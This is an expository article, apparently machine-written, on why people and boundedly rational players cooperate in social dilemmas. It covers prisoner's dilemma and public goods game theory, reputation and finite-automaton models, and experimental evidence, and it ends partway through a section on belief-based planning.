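# Why boundedly rational groups may cooperate in social dilemmas where individually rational play fails

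## Social dilemmas and what individually rational play predicts

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if none cooperates than if all do. Fishing crews face one when each boat does better by taking a larger catch but the stock collapses if they all do so. Listeners to a radio station funded by donations also face one, because they can hear it whether or not they donate. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied social dilemmas since about 1950, largely through small games played for money. People in these games cooperate much more than they would if each simply maximised their own earnings.

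Researchers disagree about why people cooperate in social dilemmas. Some explanations appeal to what people want, such as the welfare of others, while others appeal to how people think, with limited memory, time and information, and having to guess what the rest of the group will do. If the explanations based on how people think are right, a group of limited reasoners can end up richer than a group of perfect ones. Judging that requires knowing what perfect, self-interested reasoners would do, which depends on the game.

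### The two standard games

The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting. Each player's payoff depends on both players' choices.

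| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. If the other player cooperates, defecting gives a player T rather than R. If the other defects, defecting gives P rather than S. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that gives a player more than any alternative, whatever the others do. If both players defect, each gets P, though each would have got R if both had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this argument assumes very little about the players. Each needs to know only his own payoffs, not how the other ranks the outcomes or whether the other is rational.

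Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In other games, an equilibrium choice may not be dominant, because it only has to be best against what the other players are actually doing, rather than against anything they might do.

The public goods game carries the same conflict over to larger groups. Each of N players receives an endowment of e points, pays some amount c into a common pool and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it equally among all N, contributors or not. What a player needs to know is the marginal per capita return, m: what each member, including the contributor, receives for one unit paid into the pool. Then

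payoff = e − c + m × (everyone's contributions added together).

Suppose four players have 20 points each and m = 0.4. If all contribute everything, the pool holds 80 points and each player gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free-rider, who contributes nothing but shares in the others' contributions, keeps 20 points and collects 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the pool, for a total of 44. A lone contributor gives up 20 points and gets 8 back.

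| How many of the other three contribute everything | Payoff from contributing everything | Payoff from free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Free-riding earns a player 12 points more than contributing in every row, because the player gets back only 0.4 of each point contributed, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. A social dilemma requires both a loss to the contributor and a gain to the group. *Herd Behaviour in Public Goods Games* (Pereda, 2024) gives this condition as 1/N < m < 1, where N is the number of players and m is each player's return per point contributed. If m were below 1/4, four players would lose by contributing even if they all did, and if m were above 1, a selfish player would contribute anyway.

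Because the 12 points are constant, people's estimates of each other's behaviour can't by themselves explain cooperation in a single round. A player who expects three generous partners has the same reason to free-ride as one who expects none, and learning more about the group doesn't change that. Something else must connect the estimate to the decision to contribute. The game may continue, so that a contribution today draws out contributions tomorrow. The player may also treat her own choice as a sign of what people like her will choose, or just follow a habit of matching others.

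### Repetition with a known last round

According to the standard argument, repeating the game does not produce cooperation if everyone knows which round is the last, even though players can respond to free-riding in one round by free-riding in the next. In round 10 of 10, there is no future cooperation to protect, so the players defect as they would in a single-round game. In round 9, they all foresee this and know that cooperating cannot change what happens in round 10, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

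Game theorists call this backward induction. It depends much more on the players' beliefs than dominance does, because each player must expect the others to reason correctly at every later stage and to expect the same of her. Without a known last round, the argument cannot start. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium. If each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on, neither gains by defecting first as long as the game is likely enough to continue.

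Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a hundred rounds, and the pair often cooperated. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of the report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his comments was that human players cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves.

Later evidence only partly supports Nash. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) re-analyses the raw data of five experiments, with 340 participants, in which everyone knew the number of rounds. In most treatments, cooperation in the last round was close to zero or soon fell that low. Hardly anyone cooperated in the first round of two-round games, but in games of eight or ten rounds, first-round cooperation rose as participants gained experience. People learned to cooperate up to some round and then stop. With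 more experience they stopped earlier, as backward induction predicts, but this change was so slow that in the paper's simulations some cooperation survived long practice when the payoffs favoured it.

This looks like the behaviour of people who can reason backward only a few steps. But a longer game also makes mutual cooperation worth more, while the loss from a single betrayal stays the same. Embrey and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with two treatments that differed in length but not in the value of cooperating. First-round cooperation was similar in both, so the number of steps may matter less than Nash supposed.

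### When one contribution can decide the outcome

Robyn Dawes, the psychologist who formally introduced the term "social dilemma" in 1980, required that not cooperating be a dominant strategy. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, prefer a looser definition that requires only that not cooperating be tempting some of the time. Their definition includes games where the group needs a certain number of contributions and gets nothing from fewer.

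The volunteer's dilemma is the simplest of these. Any one of n players can secure a benefit b for everybody at a personal cost c, which is smaller than b. A volunteer ends up with b − c for certain, while a player who holds back gets b if someone else volunteers and nothing if nobody does. Holding back is therefore the better choice if someone else volunteers. If nobody else does, the player is pivotal, meaning that her contribution decides whether the group reaches the required threshold, and she does better by volunteering. A purely selfish player's best choice can therefore depend on her beliefs about the group, unlike in the four-person game above.

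There are n equilibria in which exactly one player volunteers, but people who choose at the same moment and cannot talk have no way of settling who it will be. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone volunteers with the same probability p. For a player to be willing to leave the matter to chance, both options must pay the same on average. Holding back pays b times the chance that at least one of the other n − 1 players volunteers, so

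b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)], which gives p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

In equilibrium, the chance of being pivotal, (1 − p)^(n−1), equals the cost divided by the benefit. If the cost is half the benefit, p is just under 30% in a group of three, about 5% in a group of 15 and below 1% in a group of 100.

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested this with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each decided once whether to volunteer, at a cost of 5 or 8 euros, for a benefit of 10 euros. In groups of three at the lower cost, 31% volunteered, almost exactly the equilibrium rate. Selfish play also predicts some volunteering in larger groups, but people volunteered far more than it predicts. At the same cost, 20% volunteered in groups of 15 and 21% in a group of 103, and every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. Only one group of about a hundred played at each cost, so the success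 of those groups is weak evidence, but a rate of 21% across 103 separate decisions is hard to reconcile with a prediction under 1%.

### What people do in public goods games

Pereda notes that people contribute about half of their endowment in a public goods game that lasts a single round. When the game repeats, contributions fall gradually without disappearing. In a 1984 experiment by Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas, with groups of four and ten, contributions averaged 51% of the endowment in the first of ten rounds and 37% in the last. Nearly all of the fall came from the groups with a low return (m = 0.3), whose contributions fell from 43% to 17%. In the groups with m = 0.75, contributions fell only from 60% to 57%. A selfish player should give nothing in either case, so the return should make no difference.

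The hope of coaxing particular partners into giving later can't fully explain early contributions, because people without lasting partners gave more in a 1988 experiment by James Andreoni. He used groups of five, 50 tokens a round and m = 0.5. Some participants kept the same partners for all ten rounds, while a computer reshuffled the rest after every round so that they had no shared future to invest in. Average contributions fell from 25.4 tokens to 12.2 among the reshuffled players, and from 24.1 to 5.8 among those with fixed partners.

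Averages also hide differences between people. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications of an experiment that classifies participants by how their contributions depend on those of others. The most common pattern by far was to give more when others give more. Free-riding was also frequent, but giving a fixed positive amount regardless of the others was very rare. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite meta-analytic shares of 61.3% for people who give more when others do and 19.2% for free-riders. In their own data, which cover 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated games, another group, about 21% of participants, kept switching between cooperative and uncooperative spells without settling into either.

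In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), 2,591 people from 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five, for stakes that were large by local standards. Groups split early into a high-contribution path and a low one, and the two rarely converged afterwards. Groups in which about 60% of members gave more than the norm in the opening rounds were very likely to finish on the high path. The estimated effect of a change in companions' contributions on a player's own contribution in the next round was almost one for one, whereas the dominance argument predicts no effect.

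### Caring about others as a rival explanation

People with no limits on their reasoning may still contribute because they value one another's earnings. In the four-person example, a player who contributes one point loses 0.6 points and gives the other three players 1.2 points in total. A perfectly rational player who values a point for someone else at more than half a point for herself will therefore contribute all 20. Embrey and colleagues list altruism, fairness and a concern for efficiency among the motives that can produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and they cannot rule these out with their data.

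Simple altruism has trouble explaining how contributions change over time. A player with a fixed regard for others faces the same trade-off in round 10 as in round 1 and should give the same amount. Hausladen and colleagues argue that differences in social preferences can account for first-round contributions but not for the volatility that follows. Preferences could help explain the later changes if people's generosity depends on how generous others seem, but a full explanation would still need to include how people estimate others' generosity.

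### Bounded rationality, heuristics and Bayes' rule

All the predictions above assume individually rational play, in which each player makes the choice that maximises their own expected payoff and assumes that it doesn't affect what the others choose. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, objected in the 1950s that people and organisations rarely have the information or computing power to maximise anything, so they search only until they find an option that is good enough. He used the term "bounded rationality" for decision-making under limits of time, memory, information or computing power.

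Such limits don't automatically favour cooperation. In a single round of the four-person game, a player can find the selfish answer with one subtraction, and one who cooperated only out of confusion would presumably stop once she understood. To favour cooperation, the limits must affect play in a more specific way. A player may be unable to look ahead through a hundred-round game, for instance, or she may bring into the laboratory a rule that serves her well elsewhere. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. The golden rule, which Van Lange and colleagues give as an example of a decision rule in social dilemmas, ignores what the others are likely to do.

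Bayes' rule, at the other end of the scale, is the standard account of how a careful reasoner learns. The probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a player in the four-person game thinks her group is equally likely to be cooperative or selfish. Each of the others contributes everything with probability 0.8 in a cooperative group and 0.2 in a selfish one. In the first round, two of the three others contribute. The probability of that result is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384 in a cooperative group and 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096 in a selfish one. The observation therefore favours the cooperative hypothesis by four to one, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.8. The number of contributors she expects among the other three rises from 1.5 to about 2, but her gain from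 free-riding in the next round is still 12 points.

Exact Bayesian updating over many hypotheses is more than most people can manage, and theorists modeling bounded rationality usually pair Bayesian updating with something cruder. Pereda's simulated players, for example, apply Bayes' rule to the distribution of donations they see in the group, then draw their own donation at random from the updated estimate, ignoring the payoffs.

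### What a "boundedly rational group" can be

"Boundedly rational group" can mean three things, and a result about one need not hold for the others. Most often it means a group of boundedly rational members who decide separately, like Pereda's simulated players or the villagers in Honduras. Each member faces alone the temptation to free-ride, and limits on memory or foresight may change how each responds.

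Members of a group can follow simple rules that together perform an inference no member performs alone. For example, people who look at popular options first and drop those that have recently done badly may together find the best option, much as a Bayesian would. This is useful when everyone wants the same thing. In a public goods game, however, free-riding is the best option for the individual who tries it, so a group that learned very well in this way could learn to free-ride and fall to 20 points each.

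A group may also decide as a unit, as a committee does when it discusses a matter and casts a single vote. If the four players decide jointly how to use their 80 points, they face no dilemma among themselves, because contributing everything turns the 80 points into 128. The committee faces a dilemma again when it plays against other committees. It may then cooperate more or less than a single person would, and experiments on people who choose individually cannot settle which.

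## Self-interested players with limited memory or uncertain opponents

Backward induction rules out cooperation in a game with a known last round only if the players have no doubt about each other's rationality and can carry out any plan, however complicated. In the 1980s, economists relaxed each of these assumptions while keeping the players entirely self-interested. They found that a small doubt about an opponent's rationality, or a limit on memory, can sustain cooperation through most of a long game.

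### A small chance of facing a tit-for-tat player

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) analyzes what happens when one player suspects that the other can play only tit-for-tat.

In the model, two players, Row and Column, repeat the prisoner's dilemma N times and add up their earnings. Each earns 0 per round if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector earns a, which is more than 1, and the cooperator earns b, which is negative. Column is almost sure that Row is rational and selfish, but she assigns a small probability δ to his being a tit-for-tat player. Row knows she has this doubt.

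A rational Row has a lot to lose by removing Column's doubt about whether he is rational. If he defects after Column has cooperated, he reveals that he is rational, because a tit-for-tat player would never do that. Once his rationality is common knowledge (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on), backward induction applies to all the remaining rounds and both players earn 0 in each. Defecting therefore earns him at most a in that round and nothing afterwards.

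Column can always try cooperating until Row first defects, and then defect for good. If Row plays tit-for-tat, she earns 1 in each of the n rounds left. If he is rational, the worst that can happen is a single betrayal, which costs her b. Writing q for her current probability that he plays tit-for-tat, she can expect at least

qn + (1 − q)b.

Suppose q is 10%, b is −1 and 100 rounds remain. Column can then expect at least 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 from cooperating in this way. If she defects throughout, she gets the payoff a from Row at most once, and then nothing. Even a small q can make cooperating worthwhile when many rounds remain, because the expected gain is q multiplied by the number of rounds left.

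Row can share in this by imitating tit-for-tat. When one player uses tit-for-tat, the two players' totals never differ by more than a − b, since at most one defection goes unreturned. Kreps and colleagues use this limit to show that a rational Row with n rounds left can expect at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a. They allow for the possibility that Column has just defected and must face one round of retaliation before cooperation resumes.

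Now suppose that Column has just cooperated and Row is tempted to defect. Defecting brings at most a. Cooperating brings at worst b in this round and leaves n − 1 rounds, which are worth at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a. Cooperating is better if

b + q(n − 2) + 3b − a > a, or n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

While more rounds than this remain, a rational Row behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player, so Column learns nothing from his cooperation and q stays at δ. She also has little reason to defect, because he will retaliate whichever kind of player he is. The number of rounds in which anyone defects therefore has an upper limit that depends on δ, a and b but not on the length of the game. If the players also avoid equilibria that are worse for both of them than some other equilibrium, neither defects while more than 1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ rounds remain.

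With a = 1.5, b = −1 and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, the formula allows defection only in the last 73 rounds, so the players are sure to cooperate in the first 27 rounds of a 100-round game and the first 927 of a 1,000-round game. Kreps and colleagues point out that the bound is loose. If Column is certain that Row plays tit-for-tat, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, but she would defect only in the last one.

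Even if Column knows that Row is rational, he may not be sure that she knows. He then still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because she benefits from cooperating. The same reasoning works if he knows that she knows, but she isn't sure that he does. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as Row's rationality is not common knowledge.

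The kind of doubt matters, however. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who each suspect that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation more than exploiting a partner. Long cooperation is then possible only if both players have this doubt, and even then it is not assured, because each will cooperate only if she expects the other to. Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

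### Machines that cannot spare the memory to count

In the model of Kreps and colleagues, a player might have a limited repertoire but probably doesn't. The Israeli game theorist Abraham Neyman limited both players in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His players know everything about the game and want only to earn as much as possible, but each must play through a machine with a limited number of states.

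Such a machine, a finite automaton, has a starting state, a fixed action for each state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the other player's last move. Its states are its only memory. Unconditional cooperation takes one state. Permanent retaliation takes two, because the machine cooperates in the first state until the other player defects, then moves to the second and defects forever. Tit-for-tat also takes two, since the machine needs to remember only the other player's last move.

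Cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in round 100 takes many more states. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives the general rule that a strategy needs one state for each different plan it can lead to for the rest of the game. At the start, the plan is to cooperate 99 times and then defect. After one round, it is to cooperate 98 times and then defect, and so on. There are 100 such plans, so the machine needs 100 states. With fewer, it would have to return to an earlier state while its partner was still cooperating, and would then keep repeating the same cooperative moves forever.

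Suppose two players play a 100-round game with a = 1.5, and neither may use a machine with more than 99 states. If both choose the two-state machine that retaliates permanently after a defection, each earns 100. A player who defected first in round 99 would earn 98 + 1.5 = 99.5, and one who defected earlier would earn less. Defecting first in round 100 would earn 100.5, but no machine with 99 or fewer states can do that against this partner. Neither player can therefore gain by switching machines, so this pair of machines is an equilibrium.

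If the players have 100 states or more, this equilibrium breaks down, and cooperation depends on using the extra states for something other than counting rounds. In outline, Neyman's construction has the players use a small part of the game to exchange randomly chosen sequences of moves. Later play has to match these sequences, and any mismatch sets off lasting punishment. A machine needs separate states for each sequence its partner might send, and the players choose a set of sequences large enough to take up nearly all the available memory. A player who set states aside for counting would be unprepared for some sequences, so she would risk losing cooperation for most of the game to gain from one defection at the end.

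Neyman's 1985 theorem gives limits on how large the machines can be. Let T be the number of rounds, and let m₁ and m₂ be the largest numbers of states that the two players' machines may have. For any whole number k there is a length T₀ such that, if T is at least T₀ and both m₁ and m₂ lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, the game has an equilibrium in which the players choose among machines at random and the average payoff per round is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. For k = 3 and 1,000 rounds, each player's limit can be anywhere from 10 states to a billion, if T₀ is at most 1,000.

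Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, extended the result to other two-player games and showed that only one player needs such a limit. The result holds if the smaller machine's limit grows with the length of the game but more slowly than any exponential function of it. Above an exponential limit, cooperation disappears. A player in a 100-round game can face about 10^30 different histories of the other's moves. A machine with a state for each history can carry out any strategy, so backward induction applies again and both players defect throughout.

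The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, even when the limits are right. Two machines that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing hers. Kreps and colleagues have a stronger result on this point, because the possibility that a player is using tit-for-tat limits the number of defections in every equilibrium they consider. Neyman also limits only the players' memory during play, and assumes they choose their machines with unlimited skill.

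### When every state has a cost

Ariel Rubinstein (1986) used the same machines in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He studied a game that never ends, where cooperation can ordinarily be an equilibrium. His players may use machines of any finite size. They compare average payoffs first, and prefer the machine with fewer states only when those payoffs are tied.

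This slight preference is enough to undermine the threat that supports cooperation. If both players use the two-state machine that retaliates permanently, neither defects, so neither machine enters its punishing state. Each player can therefore drop that state without earning less. The remaining machine always cooperates, so the other player does best by always defecting. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and abilities that degenerate when people do not use them regularly.

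In Rubinstein's game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who exploits a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator loses 1. Rubinstein proved that the players can only end up always defecting or taking turns exploiting each other, with each averaging more than 0. With equal turns, each averages 1, half of what full cooperation would give. Taking turns can last because each machine uses all its states in ordinary play. A machine keeps defecting until the other player has cooperated for the agreed number of rounds, and only then takes its own turn as victim. The same states therefore carry out both ordinary play and the threat to keep defecting if the other player refuses its turn.

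The result depends partly on when players can remove states from their machines. Rubinstein lets them replace their machines at any point in the game. If they had to keep the machines they started with, they could both defect for a while and then cooperate. Neither could drop the punishing state in advance, because they would need it for the opening. Allowing replacement during the game rules this out, because both players would discard the state as soon as the opening was over. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, later analysed the version without mid-game replacement and found that players' preference for fewer states still strongly restricts equilibrium play.

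Limits on memory can therefore help or harm cooperation. If the number of memory states is capped, a player has no reason to give up states she already has, so she keeps her threats but may lack the memory to time a betrayal well. If she instead prefers to use as few states as possible, she first gives up the threat that she never has to carry out.

### When cooperation ends in experiments

In a 1986 experiment, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against changing partners. Players typically learned to cooperate until shortly before the end of each game, and with more experience they switched to mutual defection earlier. Selten and Stoecker took this as evidence that people were slowly learning backward induction.

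Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found instead that cooperation increased as participants played more games. In their ten-round games, first-round cooperation rose from 36% in the first game to 86% in the last, and the average first defection moved from round 1.5 to round 5.5. They designed the experiment to test the model of Kreps and colleagues by varying whether participants could build a reputation and what they believed about their opponents. In one treatment, participants knew they had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat. The responses strongly supported the model.

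Embrey and colleagues reconciled the two patterns by looking at whole strategies. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperation and defection before they settle on a threshold strategy, cooperating with a cooperative partner only up to a chosen round. In the five older experiments that Embrey and colleagues re-analysed, 52% of play in the first game fitted such a strategy, and 79% in the last. As players learn it, they make many fewer stray early defections, so the average first defection comes later. But the best reply to someone who will defect from round 8 is to defect from round 7, so people who have settled on thresholds gradually lower them. In the most cooperative treatment of the team's new experiment, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

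That experiment also allows a rough check on the role of beliefs. Suppose a player is choosing between defecting throughout and cooperating until the other defects, and expects the other to do one or the other. With H rounds and the payoffs a and b as above, two conditional cooperators earn H each, a defector who meets one earns a, and a conditional cooperator who meets a defector gets b. Cooperating is the better choice if the probability of meeting a conditional cooperator is above

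−b / (H − a − b).

Embrey and colleagues used games of four or eight rounds and two sets of payoffs, an easy one (a = 2, b = −1.42) and a difficult one (a = 4, b = −2.83). Each participant played up to 30 games.

| Payoffs and length | Probability needed | Round-one cooperation, games 1–15 | Round-one cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
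| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Cooperation starts high in games where a modest hope of meeting a conditional cooperator is enough to justify it, and nearly vanishes by the last round in every game. Both patterns fit the reasoning of Kreps and colleagues well, though their formal bound is not useful for games this short. Their model also leaves out how players learn from one game to the next, changing their beliefs as they meet new partners. Embrey and colleagues found that these changes were substantial.

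Limited memory explains much less here. Defecting only in the last of eight rounds takes eight states, which people clearly have. They also settle on simple counting strategies, not the elaborate exchanges that use up the machines' states in Neyman's proof. His theorem may still matter for much longer or more complicated interactions, but it does not account for cooperation in these experiments. There is also little sign of the decay that Rubinstein described. Embrey and colleagues found nobody who cooperated regardless of what the other player did, although players in their games regularly used the threat of retaliation, which gave them a reason to keep it.

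The economist Roy Radner proposed a different kind of limit that fits the slow decline better. Players may be content with a strategy that earns almost as much as the best one. In the eight-round games with easy payoffs, some of the most popular strategies were slightly too cooperative to be optimal, but the people who used them lost very little. Players with so little to gain from defecting a round earlier may take a long time to do so.

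### Whether cooperation eventually disappears

A laboratory session is too short to show where the decline ends. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had the same people play online on 20 consecutive weekdays. The 94 who finished played up to 400 ten-round games each, with randomly chosen anonymous partners. In each round, players got 5 each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1.

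The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, and then its timing stabilized. Overall cooperation stayed above 84%. About 60% of the players behaved much as Kreps and colleagues would expect, cooperating at first and then learning to defect in the last few rounds. The other 40%, whom Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators, almost never defected first. From the second day on, they earned significantly less than the rest.

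Mao and colleagues then simulated self-interested players who learn from experience which strategies their partners use. When all players were self-interested, cooperation unravelled back to the first round. When 40% were resilient cooperators, the self-interested players mostly settled on defecting from round 9 onward, and cooperation remained stable for at least 4,000 games. Preventing complete unravelling required about 10% resilient cooperators.

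This makes self-interest a weaker explanation for cooperation than it seems in a single game. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, self-interested players can cooperate even if nobody is a tit-for-tat player, as long as they think somebody might be. But over hundreds of games people learn how others play, and a mistaken belief that some are conditional cooperators should fade. In these simulations, self-interested players keep cooperating only if some of their partners are actually willing to forgo the gain from defecting first. When asked why they did so, some of the resilient cooperators mentioned the other player's welfare or fairness. Others thought that cooperation was better for them in the long run, and some gave no reason beyond the rule they followed.

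The evidence is mixed. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative participants from their own simulations, cooperation unravelled only slightly faster. The players in the month-long experiment could also have guessed they would meet the same people again, which may have encouraged them to cooperate.

Economists have tried to explain where conditional cooperators might come from. Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, built an evolutionary model in which they arise and persist alongside rational players, so theorists no longer have to assume the uncertainty in the model of Kreps and colleagues. In Nachbar's simulations in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989), however, some cooperation could flourish for a long time, but exploiters eventually eliminated it.

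### Larger groups and single rounds

Nearly all of these results concern two players, and they do not carry over easily to a public goods game. With two players, defecting in response to a defection hurts only the player who defected first, but withdrawing from a common pool also hurts the members who kept contributing, and they may stop in turn. The hope that others will reciprocate, which sustains cooperation, is also harder to maintain in a larger group. If 40% of people are conditional cooperators, the chance that three randomly chosen partners all are is only about 6%. Neyman's framework is hard to extend to more players partly because theorists do not know in general how severely several players with limited machines can punish another.

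None of these models can explain cooperation in a single round either. A reputation is useless without a later round, and a machine needs only one state to defect once. Yet Mao and colleagues cite studies of single-round dilemmas in which 40% to 60% of people cooperate.

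## Estimating how cooperative the group is and planning ahead

A player has to know who did what to retaliate against a partner or build a reputation with one. A member of a larger group often sees only the total contribution, as when a radio station announces how much its listeners have given. She cannot retaliate against a particular defector or tell which members are conditional cooperators, but she can estimate how cooperative the group is on average, revise that estimate after every round, and consider how her own contributions might change the group's cooperativeness.

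In *Modeling other minds*, Khalvati, Park and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a model and fitted it to the choices of 29 people. The players in the model care only about their own earnings and handle probabilities correctly. They still contribute because of what they assume about the group and how long the game will last.

### A running estimate of the group

In the game that Khalvati and colleagues studied, five players each receive one unit of money per round and either contribute it or keep it. If at least k of them contribute, everyone receives two more units, including those who kept theirs. The threshold k is either two or four, and the players know which. After each round they learn how many people contributed but not who.

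Since she cannot tell the others apart, a player treats them as if each contributed with the same unknown probability, θ. If she knew θ, the chance that exactly j of the four others contribute would be

P(j) = C(4, j) × θ^j × (1 − θ)^(4 − j),

where C(4, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of four. She doesn't know θ, so she spreads her belief over all its possible values. Khalvati and colleagues describe this belief with a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Its height at θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). The two numbers work like tallies of past contributions and past refusals. A player with α = 60 and β = 40 expects each of the others to contribute with probability 0.6. So does a player with α = 3 and β = 2, but she is much less sure of it.

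With a beta distribution, Bayes' rule reduces to counting: the player adds new contributions to α and new refusals to β. Khalvati and colleagues make one change to this. People may alter their behaviour during the game, so old evidence should count for less, and the player multiplies both tallies by a decay rate γ, between 0 and 1, before adding the new counts. After a round with c contributions among the five players,

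new α = γα + c, and new β = γβ + 5 − c.

Suppose γ is 0.97, and in round 1 the player and one other person contribute. Starting from 60 and 40, the tallies become 0.97 × 60 + 2 = 60.2 and 0.97 × 40 + 3 = 41.8, so her estimate falls from 60% to 59%. In round 2 she free-rides and again one other person contributes. The tallies become 0.97 × 60.2 + 1 = 59.4 and 0.97 × 41.8 + 4 = 44.5, so her estimate falls to 57%. A player who started with 3 and 2 would learn much faster from the same rounds.

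| | Contributors among the five | Confident player (α, β) | Her estimate | Unsure player (α, β) | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | | 60, 40 | 60% | 3, 2 | 60% |
| After round 1 | 2 | 60.2, 41.8 | 59% | 4.9, 4.9 | 50% |
| After round 2 | 1 | 59.4, 44.5 | 57% | 5.8, 8.8 | 40% |

Khalvati and colleagues include the player's own contribution in the count c because they assume that what she does now will affect what the others do later. The same arithmetic could describe someone who takes her own choice as evidence about people like her, but in this model counting her own contribution changes only her forecast for later rounds.

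### Why looking one round ahead is not enough

Estimating the group correctly gives a selfish player no reason to contribute in this game if she thinks only about the current round. Her payoff depends on what the four others do:

| | The others reach the threshold without her | The others are exactly one short | The others are further short |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Free-ride** | 3 | 1 | 1 |

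A player who contributes gains one unit if she is pivotal and loses one unit otherwise, so she gains on average only if the probability that she is pivotal is above one half.

With a threshold of two, she is pivotal when exactly one of the four others contributes, which has probability 4θ(1 − θ)³. This is largest at θ = 1/4, where it equals (3/4)³, or about 0.42. With a threshold of four, she is pivotal when exactly three of the others contribute, which has probability 4θ³(1 − θ). This has the same maximum, at θ = 3/4. If she is uncertain about θ, her chance of being pivotal is an average of such values, so it can't exceed 0.42. Even in the best case, contributing loses her 1 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.16 units on average, so a player who maximises her payoff one round at a time never contributes, whatever she believes about θ.

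The proof assumes that each player treats the others as interchangeable and independent. If three of them always contributed and the fourth never did, a fifth player facing a threshold of four would be pivotal every time, so contributing would be her best choice. Four contributors and one free-rider are in fact an equilibrium of the single round. Anonymity makes this equilibrium hard to arrange, but a player who saw exactly three others contribute in round after round could reasonably expect three again. The players in the model would still treat the next count as four separate draws. The bound of 0.42 therefore rules out short-sighted contributions only for people who think this way.

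### Planning over later rounds

Khalvati and colleagues model players as looking further ahead, using a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for choosing a series of actions when the decision-maker can't directly see the state of the world. The framework specifies the possible states, the available actions, the reward for each action in each state, how actions change the state, and what the decision-maker observes. Here the hidden state is θ, the actions are contributing and free-riding, and the observation is the number of contributors. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

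Since the player can't see θ, she bases her plan on her belief about it. Such problems are usually very hard to solve exactly because there are so many possible beliefs. In this game the calculation is manageable because two numbers, α and β, describe the whole belief. The player starts at the last round and finds the best action for every pair of α and β. She then steps back a round, adds the reward for that round to the value of the beliefs it may lead to, and so on back to the first round.

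Contributing can now benefit the player in two ways. It may help the group reach the threshold in this round, and it adds one to α instead of β, so the player expects the others to contribute more often from then on.

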